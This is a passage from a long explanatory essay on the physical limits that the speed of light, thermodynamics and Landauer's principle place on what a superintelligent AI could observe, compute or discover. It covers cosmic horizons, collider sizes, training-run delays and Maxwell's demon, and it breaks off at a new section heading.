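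Even so, the design took only a few days out of eleven months. The final trial began in July with about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. They could have had an answer sooner by deliberately infecting fewer volunteers. Supporters argued that each month saved would prevent many deaths, while opponents pointed out that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. British researchers began deliberately infecting healthy young volunteers in March 2021, three months after the vaccine's approval in America.

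## What the speed of light forbids

Light takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth, and nobody can shorten that delay the way people can shorten a vaccine trial by changing the rules. If the Sun went dark, no instrument on Earth could detect the change sooner, because no influence, including gravity, travels faster than light. This limit puts some knowledge permanently out of reach and delays much more, though it hardly affects most laboratory work.

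### Light cones

Physicists show the limit on a diagram with distance running sideways and time running upwards. Light from an event (a particular place and moment) traces two diagonal lines that spread apart as they rise. The region between them is the event's future light cone, which contains everything the event could affect (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). Two more lines converge on the event from below and enclose its past light cone, which contains everything that could have affected it. An observer can have evidence only of events in their past light cone. For a star ten light-years away, that includes what happened there eleven years ago but not what happened there last year.

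However fast a computer is, it can work only on data that have already arrived from within its past light cone. It can still use those data to predict an event that nobody here can yet observe. The event cannot have influenced the data, but the two may have common causes.

Jupiter provides an example of each situation. Its light takes 35 to 52 minutes to reach the Earth, but astronomers can calculate where the planet is now. In 1993 they found a comet near Jupiter, worked out that it would hit the planet, and had their telescopes ready when it did in July 1994. In July 2009 an amateur astronomer in Australia noticed a fresh dark scar on Jupiter. Something had struck the planet, but nobody could have predicted the impact because nobody had seen the object coming.

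Sometimes the data for a prediction come from the event itself, because some of its light arrives by a quicker route. In November 2014 astronomers saw four images of one exploding star, because a galaxy's gravity had bent its light along four different paths. They calculated that light on a longer path would produce another image nearby, probably within about a year. The Hubble Space Telescope photographed that image on 11 December 2015, more than nine billion years after the explosion.

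Information can also reach the Earth and be lost. Ord points out that distant observations come almost entirely from the very edge of the past light cone, because most of the light that reached the Earth earlier left no record. Occasionally, more light from the same event arrives later by a longer path. In 2008 astronomers analysed light from a supernova that Tycho Brahe had watched in 1572. This light had first travelled away from the Earth and then bounced off a cloud of dust, so it arrived more than four centuries after the light Brahe saw.

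Quantum entanglement does not get around the limit. In 2015, physicists in Delft measured 245 pairs of entangled electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, too quickly for light to travel from one side to the other in time. The two sets of results agreed more closely than any instructions the electrons might have carried with them could explain. But each set on its own looked random. The physicists could see the pattern only by comparing the two sets, which they could not bring together faster than light.

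### The cosmic event horizon

On the largest scale, space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. If a galaxy is too distant, light heading for it never arrives. The light is like an ant crawling towards the far end of a rubber band that someone stretches faster and faster.

Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, distinguishes two boundaries that people often confuse. The particle horizon is the greatest distance from which light could have reached us since the universe began. Ord puts it at 46.4 billion light-years, which is possible in a universe 13.8 billion years old because the places that sent the light have since moved further away. The event horizon is the greatest distance that light leaving now could ever reach, which Ord puts at 16.5 billion light-years. Because light takes as long in one direction as in the other, we will never see an event that happens today beyond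 the event horizon.

The volume inside the event horizon is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 per cent, of the volume inside the particle horizon. Nobody on Earth will ever observe what is happening today in the other 95 per cent of the observable universe. Davis notes that this region contains most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field. We see those galaxies by light they emitted billions of years ago.

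This limits science less than it may seem to, because old light is still arriving. According to Ord, it will eventually reveal the early state of regions that are now up to 62.9 billion light-years away. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) calls event horizons irrelevant to observational cosmology. It treats the visual horizon, the distance to the furthest matter whose light we can detect, as the important boundary. Because the universe was opaque for its first 380,000 years, the visual horizon is about 45 billion light-years away, slightly inside the particle horizon. Neutrinos and gravitational waves from that opaque period might still reach us.

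Some questions about the whole universe may therefore be impossible to answer by observation. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* argues that the visual horizon limits what anyone can establish about the universe's shape on the largest scales. This limit would not apply if the universe were so small that light had already travelled all the way round it, but Ord says the evidence strongly suggests it is much larger. A superintelligence might find a theory that passes every available test and implies that space is infinite, but it could not confirm by observation that space is infinite.

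What a reasoner can discover also depends on when it starts work. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years our small group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others. Davis suggests that astronomers living long after the other galaxies have disappeared would find it hard to discover that the universe is expanding or that it began in a big bang. Even if they were far more intelligent than we are and knew every law they could test within their own galaxies, they would lack the evidence unless somebody had kept the old records.

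These figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Davis reports hints in recent surveys that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, may change over time. If the acceleration stopped permanently, there might be no event horizon.

### Experiments at a distance

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A scientist on Earth who tells a rover to drill into a rock must therefore wait between 6 and 45 minutes, plus the drilling time, to learn what happened. This delay makes it impossible to steer a rover in real time, and NASA's Perseverance has chosen its own path for most of its driving. A more capable AI on Mars could also choose its own experiments. But getting a spacecraft there takes about seven months, and good launch dates come only every 26 months.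 Better rockets could shorten the journey a great deal before the speed of light limited it.

The nearest star beyond the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. Data from an instrument sent there could not reach Earth in less than 8.5 years, even if the instrument travelled at almost the speed of light. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016, proposed using lasers to push tiny probes to a fifth of that speed. Such a probe would take about 21 years to arrive, and its signal would take another 4.25 years to return, for a total of about 25 years. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, would take about 75,000 years to cover the same distance.

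The delay is worse when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose a laboratory already orbiting Proxima Centauri is controlled from Earth. A series of ten experiments, each designed after seeing the previous result, would take at least 85 years. If an AI in the laboratory designed them instead, the only signal delay would be the 4.25 years the final result took to reach Earth.

### Inside the laboratory

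In most experiments, the person or machine reasoning about the results is already nearby. PoLARIS, the automated system that makes nanomaterials in droplets, takes six minutes per experiment, about eleven billion times as long as light takes to cross a ten-metre laboratory. Even in a clinical trial with hospitals on every continent, the results could reach a central computer within a fraction of a second, but the patients may take years to recover or fall ill.

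Even a delay that is long compared with the experiment need not slow the research. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the ring near Geneva where physicists smash protons together, two bunches of protons cross every 25 billionths of a second. Light travels 7.5 metres in that time, and ATLAS, one of the detectors, is 46 metres long, so debris from one crossing is still flying outwards when the next happens. The electronics record the time of each signal so that physicists can tell which crossing it came from. The delay makes each result arrive slightly late but doesn't reduce the number of results the detector collects.

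### A collider for the Planck energy

The speed of light would matter much more in an experiment that reached the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). An experiment needs that much energy to directly probe the Planck length, the scale at which rival theories of quantum gravity should clearly differ.

In a ring-shaped collider, magnets bend the particles' path into a circle, and faster particles are harder to bend. For a particle with the charge of a proton, the rule is

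momentum in GeV = 0.3 × field in tesla × radius in metres.

At these speeds, the momentum in GeV is practically the same number as the energy. The LHC's magnets produce a field of about 8.3 tesla, and its design energy is 7,000 GeV per proton. The rule then gives a radius of 2,800 metres, which is how tightly its magnets really do bend the beam. For the Planck energy, the same magnets would need a radius of

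1.2 × 10¹⁹ / (0.3 × 8.3) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸ metres,

or about 500 light-years. A proton would take more than 3,000 years to go round once. The LHC's protons make about 13 million laps while it brings them up to full energy. The same number of laps in the larger ring would take around 40 billion years, three times the present age of the universe.

Most of the factors the estimate leaves out make the problem worse. For example, a real ring needs straight sections, which make the LHC about 50% larger than its magnets alone require. However, the ring could be smaller if two beams collided head-on, because each would need only half the total energy, and stronger magnets would shrink it in proportion to their strength.

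The most serious omission is the energy that charged particles radiate when they turn. An LHC proton loses only about a billionth of its energy in each lap, but with magnets of the same strength that fraction grows as the square of the energy. At roughly 30,000 times the LHC's energy, in a ring with a radius of about 90,000 kilometres, a proton would radiate as much energy in one lap as it carries. The Planck energy is more than 50 billion times higher than that, so the 500-light-year ring would not work even if someone built it.

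A straight accelerator avoids the bending. CLIC, a proposed collider, would give particles 0.1 GeV per metre, so it would have to be about 13,000 light-years long to reach the Planck energy. By sending particles through plasma, a gas of charged particles, physicists have given them hundreds of times more energy per metre over short distances. If physicists could sustain that rate, the machine would need to be only a few dozen light-years long. But collisions between particles generally become rarer as the energy rises, so the machine would also need an enormously intense beam to produce any worth studying.

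A superintelligence would presumably look for another kind of test. It could watch a very large amount of matter for an extremely rare event, as the Super-Kamiokande detector does for proton decay. Many theories that predict this decay attribute it to processes at around 10¹⁶ GeV, about a thousandth of the Planck energy. The superintelligence could also use the early universe as its accelerator. Many cosmologists think the universe began with a brief burst of extremely fast expansion, which should have produced gravitational waves that left a faint twist in the oldest light. Measurements published in 2021 found no such twist and ruled out some simple versions of the idea.

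The proposed test of whether gravity can entangle two tiny masses would need only a laboratory, and the timing of light from distant explosions has already eliminated some theories. Each of these tests checks one prediction, which several theories may share, so they could rule out some theories without identifying the correct one. Still, they show that 3,000 years per lap is not a minimum time for testing quantum gravity.

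### Large minds and fast minds

The speed of light also limits the computer that runs the AI. Light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3 GHz processor, so a signal takes at least 3,000 cycles to cross a data centre 300 metres wide.

A signal following the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet takes at least 67 milliseconds. People barely notice that delay on the telephone. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, it would feel like 18.5 hours, and a reply would take twice as long. The table gives the shortest possible wait for a reply from various places.

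| Reply from | Shortest wait | Wait as experienced at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| The far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 37 hours |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 30 days |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 12 to 85 years |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |

Experiments can impose much longer waits than these. A human cell takes about a day to divide, which the same mind would experience as about 2,700 years. For a mind on Earth studying cells, the time needed to send a message to any laboratory on the planet would be negligible compared with the wait for a result.

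The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg worked out how a machine's size restricts its speed. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses the ratio

*S* = *L* / (*v* × *t*),

where *L* is the machine's length, *v* is the speed of its signals and *t* is the time its parts take for one step. *S* is roughly the number of steps a part could complete while waiting for news from the other end. In a human brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres a second and a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second per step, so *S* is about 1. Sandberg put the figure for microprocessors of the time at between 0.001 and 0.01 and warned that it was growing. A modern chip 3 centimetres across, running at 3 GHz, would have an *S* of 0.3 even if its signals travelled at the full speed of light, and real wires are slower.

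A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculates that a machine working in the same way and at the same speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays began to slow it down. The limit shrinks in proportion to speed, so a mind a million times faster could be at most 30 metres across. A mind ten times faster again would have to fit into 3 metres, with only a thousandth of the volume for its hardware. A designer can therefore make a mind large or fast, but one that is both will spend much of its time waiting for signals to travel between its parts.

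Sandberg also considers computers the size of planets, known as Jupiter brains. A solid ball of diamond could reach a radius of about 9,760 kilometres before its own gravity crushed the bonds between its atoms. A less dense ball could be larger and heavier, with more computing power but longer delays. A later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives the average signal time between two random points in a ball of radius *R* as 36*R*/35*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. For the diamond ball, that is about 33 milliseconds, or more than nine hours for the mind in the table.

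In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts adds that spreading a computer over a hundred times the floor space increases the typical distance between its processors tenfold. He also calculates that roughly 10³⁷ graphics processors in one place would collapse into a black hole. Sandberg's diamond ball shows that an ordinary solid computer would run into problems at a far smaller size.

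A large machine can still think quickly about many things at once. Sandberg points out that people can react fast although the brain as a whole is slow, because lower-level systems handle most of the work on their own. A large mind could have the same structure, with fast local parts and a slower level that coordinates them. Scientists in different countries once worked similarly, thinking for weeks between letters. This arrangement suits a search through a million separate compounds better than a long chain of reasoning that needs facts from every part of the machine.

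The speed of light delays data from distant telescopes, but it does not limit how many telescopes can send data at once. It is therefore a poor reason to expect that a planet-sized brain would run out of things to think about. Rik van Riel had argued on a mailing list that nobody could supply such a brain with enough information, if only because of the speed of light, and *Re: Bioastronomy* (Sandberg, 1999) was a reply to him.

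### The delay limit on training runs

Delays between processors may also limit how large a model AI developers can train in a given time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates where that limit would fall.

A computer training a language model must process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters before it starts on the next batch. Within each batch, the data pass through the model's layers one after another, first forwards and then backwards. More processors can share the work within a layer, but they cannot start on the next layer until the current one is finished.

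Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the calculation in a simple form. A widely used rule says that a model with *N* parameters should learn from about 20*N* tokens. With *B* tokens in a batch, that takes 20*N*/*B* batches. If the model has *n* layers, with two matrix multiplications in each direction, every batch requires 4*n* multiplications in sequence. If none of these can take less than a time *t*, and the whole run must finish within a time *T*, then

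*N* ≤ *TB* / (80*nt*).

If a training run lasts three months and uses batches of four million tokens, a model with 120 layers can have at most about 400 trillion parameters, assuming each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds. Training it would take around 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, about 400,000 times as many as Epoch AI estimated for the largest known model at the time. Adding processors would not raise this limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that training would become inefficient at a much smaller scale, about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because processors would spend too long moving data.

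The speed of light accounts for little of this limit. In 9 microseconds light travels 2.7 kilometres, much further than most signals need to go. About half of the 9 microseconds is the shortest time that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured for a multiplication on one processor, and the rest allows for delays in the network equipment. They think cutting the total tenfold may be the most that anything like present technology can achieve. This would allow a hundred times as much computation, since the number of operations grows with the square of *N*. Light covers only 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds, so the size of the building would then start to matter.

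The estimate also depends on how large a batch can be before extra text stops improving each adjustment. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues reported that this largest useful batch grows with the amount of training text, and faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Epoch AI calculates that efficiency would then start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁸. On the original paper's most optimistic assumptions, the absolute limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ operations, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* lists four possible constraints (delay, electricity, chips and data) and concludes that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

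Developers could also use more computation by training for longer, since a run four times as long could use sixteen times as much. The limit applies only to training a single model. Developers can then run thousands of copies of the trained model on separate problems, and the copies don't have to wait for one another unless they need each other's results.

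## What the second law and energy forbid

Processors need cooling as well as fast connections, because the second law of thermodynamics makes some of their heat unavoidable. The same law also means that acquiring knowledge takes energy.

An ice cube melts in warm water, but lukewarm water never separates into ice and hot water. The total energy is the same either way, so the conservation of energy can't explain the difference. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann explained it by counting. Molecules have vastly more arrangements that look like lukewarm water than arrangements that look like ice in hot water, so their random motion practically never takes them back. If *W* is the number of arrangements that fit a description such as "lukewarm water", the entropy is

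*S* = *k* ln *W*,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The second law says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. It follows that no engine can keep turning heat into work when everything around it is at one temperature. A ship, for example, can't power itself by cooling the sea.

The second law is probabilistic. A molecule has an even chance of being in the left half of its box, but the chance that a hundred molecules are all there is about one in 10³⁰.

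### A molecule in a box

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, now called Maxwell's demon, that could violate the second law. It watches the molecules of a gas and works a tiny door between two chambers, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools down, and an engine can run on the temperature difference.

Leo Szilard reduced the idea to one molecule in 1929. The demon slides a partition into the middle of a box and looks to see which half the molecule is in. It then lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side, while heat from the surroundings replaces the energy the molecule loses. One molecule in a volume *v* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*v*, where *T* is the temperature, so the work done as its space grows from half the box to the whole box is

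∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v* = *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, each cycle yields 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, so lifting an apple by a metre would take about 3.4 × 10²⁰ cycles. But each cycle, using only one bit of the demon's information, seems to turn heat into work at a single temperature, which the second law forbids.

Szilard thought that the measurement must create enough entropy to make up for the gain (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025, *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*). In 1951 Léon Brillouin supported this with a model in which the demon needs light to see the molecule. Most physicists now accept an explanation by two IBM researchers, Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, which attributes the entropy to something other than the measurement.

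Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* considers a memory that starts in a standard state. Measurement changes the memory to L if the molecule is on the left and to R if it is on the right. The two possibilities remain distinct, so a suitable machine could run the measurement backwards, and the measurement need not give off heat. To use the engine again, the demon must return the memory to the standard state, whether it holds L or R. The basic laws of physics never merge two complete states of the world into one, so the difference between L and R must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. That motion is heat, and it must amount to at least *kT* ln 2, exactly the energy the engine gained.

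John Earman and John Norton tried to avoid the dissipation from erasing the demon's memory by giving the demon a program. If the memory reads R, the demon follows one set of instructions, which ends by changing R to L. If it reads L, the demon follows another set, which leaves the memory alone. Each set is reversible on its own. Bennett replied that both sets lead to the same instruction, "insert the partition", and that merging them is an erasure because the machine's state no longer shows which set it followed.

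Bennett gives more credit to another of their objections, that Landauer's principle depends on the second law and so can't serve as independent proof of it. He accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the law, but thinks it useful for seeing where a proposed demon must fail. *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) quotes Benjamin Schumacher's version of the second law: "No physical process has as its sole result the erasure of information."

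### What a bit is worth

Researchers still disagree about whether measurement or erasure foils Maxwell's demon. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) cites a 2025 article whose title attributes the demon's failure to the entropy produced by measurement, "Not Erasure". Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda have shown why both sides can find examples that support their view.

They began with the gain. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, proved that the work anyone can extract from a system at temperature *T* by measuring it and reacting to the result satisfies

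*W* ≤ −Δ*F* + *kTI*.

Δ*F* is the change in the system's free energy, the part of its energy available for work. This change is zero for an engine that returns to its starting point. *I* is the mutual information between the system and the measurement, with one bit counted as ln 2. Without the last term, this is the ordinary second law.

An unreliable detector illustrates the formula. Suppose it identifies the molecule's side correctly nine times out of ten, which provides 0.53 bits of information. The demon can't let the partition move all the way, because whenever the detector was wrong, squeezing the molecule into no space would take unlimited work. It does best to stop the partition when the side the detector indicated fills 90 per cent of the box. A correct reading then yields 0.59*kT* of work and a wrong one loses 1.61*kT*, for an average gain of 0.37*kT*, or 0.53 × *kT* ln 2. A demon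 that tossed a coin instead would have no information and would do best to leave the partition where it was.

Sagawa and Ueda then turned to the costs. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed that

*W*(measuring) + *W*(erasing) ≥ *kTI*.

The second law sets a minimum only for the total energy used in measurement and erasure. In an ordinary memory, where 0 and 1 are physically alike, measuring need not take any energy, and erasing a random bit takes *kT* ln 2. In a lopsided memory, such as a box in which a molecule has four times as much room in state 0 as in state 1, resetting to 0 need not take any energy, because the molecule's extra room makes up for the lost information. Recording the measurement then takes *kT* ln 2 on average. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) points out that earlier proofs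 of this minimum assume particular kinds of measurement and feedback, and extends the analysis to more general ones.

Experiments have confirmed the arithmetic. Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres wide, to a glass surface in liquid and used electric fields to create something like a spiral staircase. Collisions with surrounding molecules sometimes turned the beads up a step and more often down. A camera and computer checked their position every 44 milliseconds. When the beads were in the right place, the computer switched the fields so that they couldn't easily slip back, which let them climb. The measurements provided 0.22*kT* of information per cycle, and the beads gained 0.062*kT* more energy than the switching supplied, an efficiency of 28 per cent. The gain was about 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts, and a desktop computer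 drawing 60 watts uses about 10²² times as much.

*Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014) describes an engine made of two tiny metal islands between which an electron can jump. A detector found which island held an extra electron, a voltage trapped it there, and the engine then extracted heat from its surroundings as it returned to its starting conditions. *Thermodynamics in Single-Electron Circuits and Superconducting Qubits* (2018) reports that measurements on such a device agreed to within 8 per cent with an equation that includes the mutual information. Physicists have since demonstrated quantum versions, such as the one in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026).

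Other experiments have tested how much energy it takes to erase information. They measure either the heat released or the work done in resetting a one-bit memory, as *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) explains. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), the memory was a particle in water that electric forces kept in one of two places. As the experimenters erased more slowly, the average work fell towards *kT* ln 2. When they moved the particle similarly but without merging two states into one, the average work fell towards zero.

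### Knowledge as perpetual motion

Yudkowsky used the demon in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (27 February 2008) to argue that forming accurate beliefs about a thing requires physically interacting with it. He argues that a method of forming them without evidence would amount to a perpetual-motion machine.

He starts from Liouville's theorem, which says that the volume of possible states of a closed system never shrinks as the system changes. In a simple example, a glass of water has four possible states, one of which is cold, and a demon's memory also has four. If the demon knows the water's state, each memory state matches one water state, so there are four possible pairs of memory and water states. The demon can use its knowledge to put the water into the cold state every time. Its memory may still be in any of four states, so there are still four possible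 pairs, and the theorem holds.

If the demon's beliefs have nothing to do with the water, there are sixteen possible pairs of belief and water state, and no physical process can map all sixteen to the four in which the water is cold. If the demon could cool the water by acting on such beliefs about molecular speeds, it could turn warm water into ice and electricity forever.

Yudkowsky says that gaining information about something takes thermodynamic work. By Sagawa and Ueda's inequality, this is true over a full cycle, and he treats the question of whether Maxwell's demon must do the work to measure or to erase as a matter of wording. But a reasoner with plenty of blank memory can put off the work for a long time, so the argument, though sound, proves less than it may seem to.

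The interaction can also be indirect, as it was for the astronomers who predicted the comet's collision with Jupiter. An AI that has read an astronomer's notebook is physically connected to the stars through the telescope and the ink. All the existing data is evidence of this kind.

Yudkowsky sets logical truths aside as a complication. Knowing a theorem doesn't reveal where any particular molecule is, so it can't be used to cool a glass of water. The second law therefore imposes no minimum on the evidence needed to do mathematics or to work out the consequences of known physical laws.

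For everything else, the essay rules out knowledge that has no correlation with its object, but it does not specify how much new evidence a question needs. It is therefore consistent with *That Alien Message*, which Yudkowsky published the same year, because the grids in that story are evidence, however few they are. It is also consistent with a biologist's expectation of needing another thirty years of experiments.

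The minimum energy per bit also doesn't tell us how long discovery must take. At *kT* ln 2 per bit, the fewer than six bits in the unexplained movement of Mercury's orbit correspond to at most 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, but astronomers took generations to collect them. The essay does offer a test for particular claims. If someone says that a superintelligence would know a certain fact, it is fair to ask what chain of physical causes connects that fact with the machine's data. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, leads to the same question.

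### Where the past goes

If different pasts always lead to different presents, as Liouville's theorem suggests, a complete description of the present would determine everything that ever happened. From that description, Laplace's intellect could run the equations backwards and work out what was written in a letter that someone burned unread in 1750.

A real machine couldn't recover the words, because their traces dispersed, as the second law describes. The ink and paper became ash, warm gas and light. In principle, the motion of the gas molecules still depended on the words, but that dependence was spread across all the molecules together. Describing the molecules in a single litre of air takes about 10²⁴ bits, and the smoke soon mixed with the whole atmosphere.

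Each collision between molecules also multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by roughly 200, and each molecule collides several billion times a second. Even if someone knew every position and speed in a litre of air to one part in 10³⁰, which quantum mechanics forbids, the errors would swamp a backward calculation after about 13 collisions, or two billionths of a second. Some of the fire's light may also have escaped through a window into space, in which case it is now more than 270 light-years away.

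What people can recover depends on whether a trace stayed intact. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that nobody could unroll. But the ink survived, and in 2023 a team of students used X-ray scans and machine learning to read more than 2,000 characters inside one of the scrolls. A superintelligence could surely do much more of this. Many texts that historians consider lost may still exist as stains, impressions or quotations.

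DNA breaks down over time, even in ice. The oldest DNA anyone has read, from frozen ground in Greenland, is about two million years old, while the last tyrannosaurs died 66 million years ago. Birds and crocodiles share ancestors with tyrannosaurs, so an AI could compare their genomes to infer parts of a tyrannosaur's. But a mutation that arose only in the tyrannosaur lineage and left no mark on the bones may have left no readable trace. If so, no experiment could recover it either. Someone could build a plausible tyrannosaur genome and test whether it worked, but that wouldn't show whether it was the one that existed.

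### How fast matter can compute

Landauer's limit turns a power supply into a computing budget. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, is enough to erase

10⁹ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second

at room temperature. Cooling the computer lowers the cost of each erasure, but on Earth a perfect refrigerator would use up exactly what the computer saved.

Another limit applies even to a computer that erases nothing. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least

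*t* = πħ / 2*E*

to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. Here ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. The energy has to be present, but the computer need not use it up. Dividing it among many processors doesn't help, because each one then works more slowly and the total stays the same.

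In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that speed, the laptop would have to convert all of its matter into energy. If it had a volume of one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

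Lloyd also calculates a figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and could change 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for the ultimate laptop that are a thousand times tighter for parallel work and a billion times tighter for serial work, but its figure for ordinary matter is 10³⁹, only ten times lower than Lloyd's. Nobody knows how to build anything close to either machine.

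In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd treated the universe as the largest possible computer. He added up the energy of all the matter within the cosmic horizon, then multiplied the rate of operations this energy permits by the age of the universe. He found that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. Including information that gravity might store raises the number of bits to 10¹²⁰, but that estimate depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has. By his generous estimate, all human-built computers had performed some 10³¹ operations by about 2001.

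The same numbers are the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately, and no machine made from part of the universe could reach them.

### Brute force and approximation

These limits allow a great deal of computation, but exhaustive calculation quickly exceeds them. The simplest table of amplitudes for 1,000 electrons on a grid of 1,000 points would have 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰⁰, entries. If every operation in the history of the universe had filled in one entry, only one part in 10²⁸⁸⁰ of the table would now be full. Antisymmetry reduces the table to about 10⁶⁰⁰ entries with spin included, which is still far too many to compute.

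Better hardware would hardly help. If each bit could store one amplitude and spin were ignored, all 10⁹⁰ bits in the universe could hold the table for about 54 electrons on that grid. Titanium dioxide's repeating unit has 76. A billion times as much memory would add only about seven electrons.

None of this rules out a good approximation, because approximate methods don't require writing out the table. Physicists have already calculated energy levels for a silicon cluster with more than 35,000 electrons. Even titotal's 19,000-year GW calculation would take only about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, if each of the 128 processor cores performs 40 billion a second. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a gigawatt computer running at the Landauer limit could perform all the erasures in about a hundredth of a second. Physics therefore allows far more computation than problems of this sort need,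 though extra energy wouldn't make the GW method any more accurate.

Roberts instead uses the ultimate limits to argue against imagining an AI with unbounded computing power. A large enough pile of processors must collapse into a black hole, because its mass grows in proportion to the number of processors, *N*, but its radius grows only as the cube root of *N*. With the servers in his example, the pile would need a mass of more than 100 million Suns to collapse. Turning the entire Earth into such servers would provide about 4 × 10²³ processors, far short of the 10³⁷ he needs.

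He concludes that a cycle of AI systems designing better AI systems must stop somewhere. That is true, but the stopping point is so remote that it rules out very little. Roberts largely accepts this. He observes that people do science without any graphics processors, so it isn't clear that a physical limit on computing would keep an AI from doing it. He thinks such limits matter to someone who pictures AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to someone who sees it as a new technology.

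### Present chips and reversible ones

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is enough energy to erase 250 million bits at the Landauer limit. One multiplication involves many small logical steps, but even if it erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient.

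Much of the gap exists because chips must be reliable. A chip stores a bit as a charge of many electrons so that random thermal motion won't change it. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier of height *B* is roughly *e*^(−*B*/*kT*) per attempt. With a barrier of *kT* ln 2, the chance is one in two, which makes the memory useless. At 40*kT* it is about one in 10¹⁷. Chips also spend a lot of energy charging the wires between transistors. Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before heat causes calculation errors. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that current types of chip could become about 200 times as efficient before reaching their limits.

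Reversible computing could use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to steps that lose information. An ordinary AND gate loses information because it takes two bits and returns one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and returns all three, flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Because those two bits are unchanged, a second pass through the gate undoes the first.

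Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps. It keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results. It ends with only the input and the answer, and in principle gives off no heat. He notes that cells come close to this when they copy DNA into RNA, through chemical reactions that can run in either direction.

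In many reversible designs, the heat given off at each step is proportional to how fast the machine runs, so saving energy means running more slowly. Ten times as many processors, each running at a tenth of the speed, would do the same work in the same time for about a tenth of the power. That scaling would hold until leaking current and error correction used most of the energy. Lloyd mentions working reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, but the AI industry still uses chips that erase information.

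A reversible computer can clear its intermediate results by retracing its steps, because it still has the input. It can't clear a measurement of the outside world this way, because the thing it measured has usually changed or gone. To reuse that memory, it has to erase the record, which dissipates at least the energy set by Landauer's limit as heat. For a billion terabytes of old data, that minimum is about 23 joules, enough to lift an apple about 23 metres.

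## How forecasters have treated these limits

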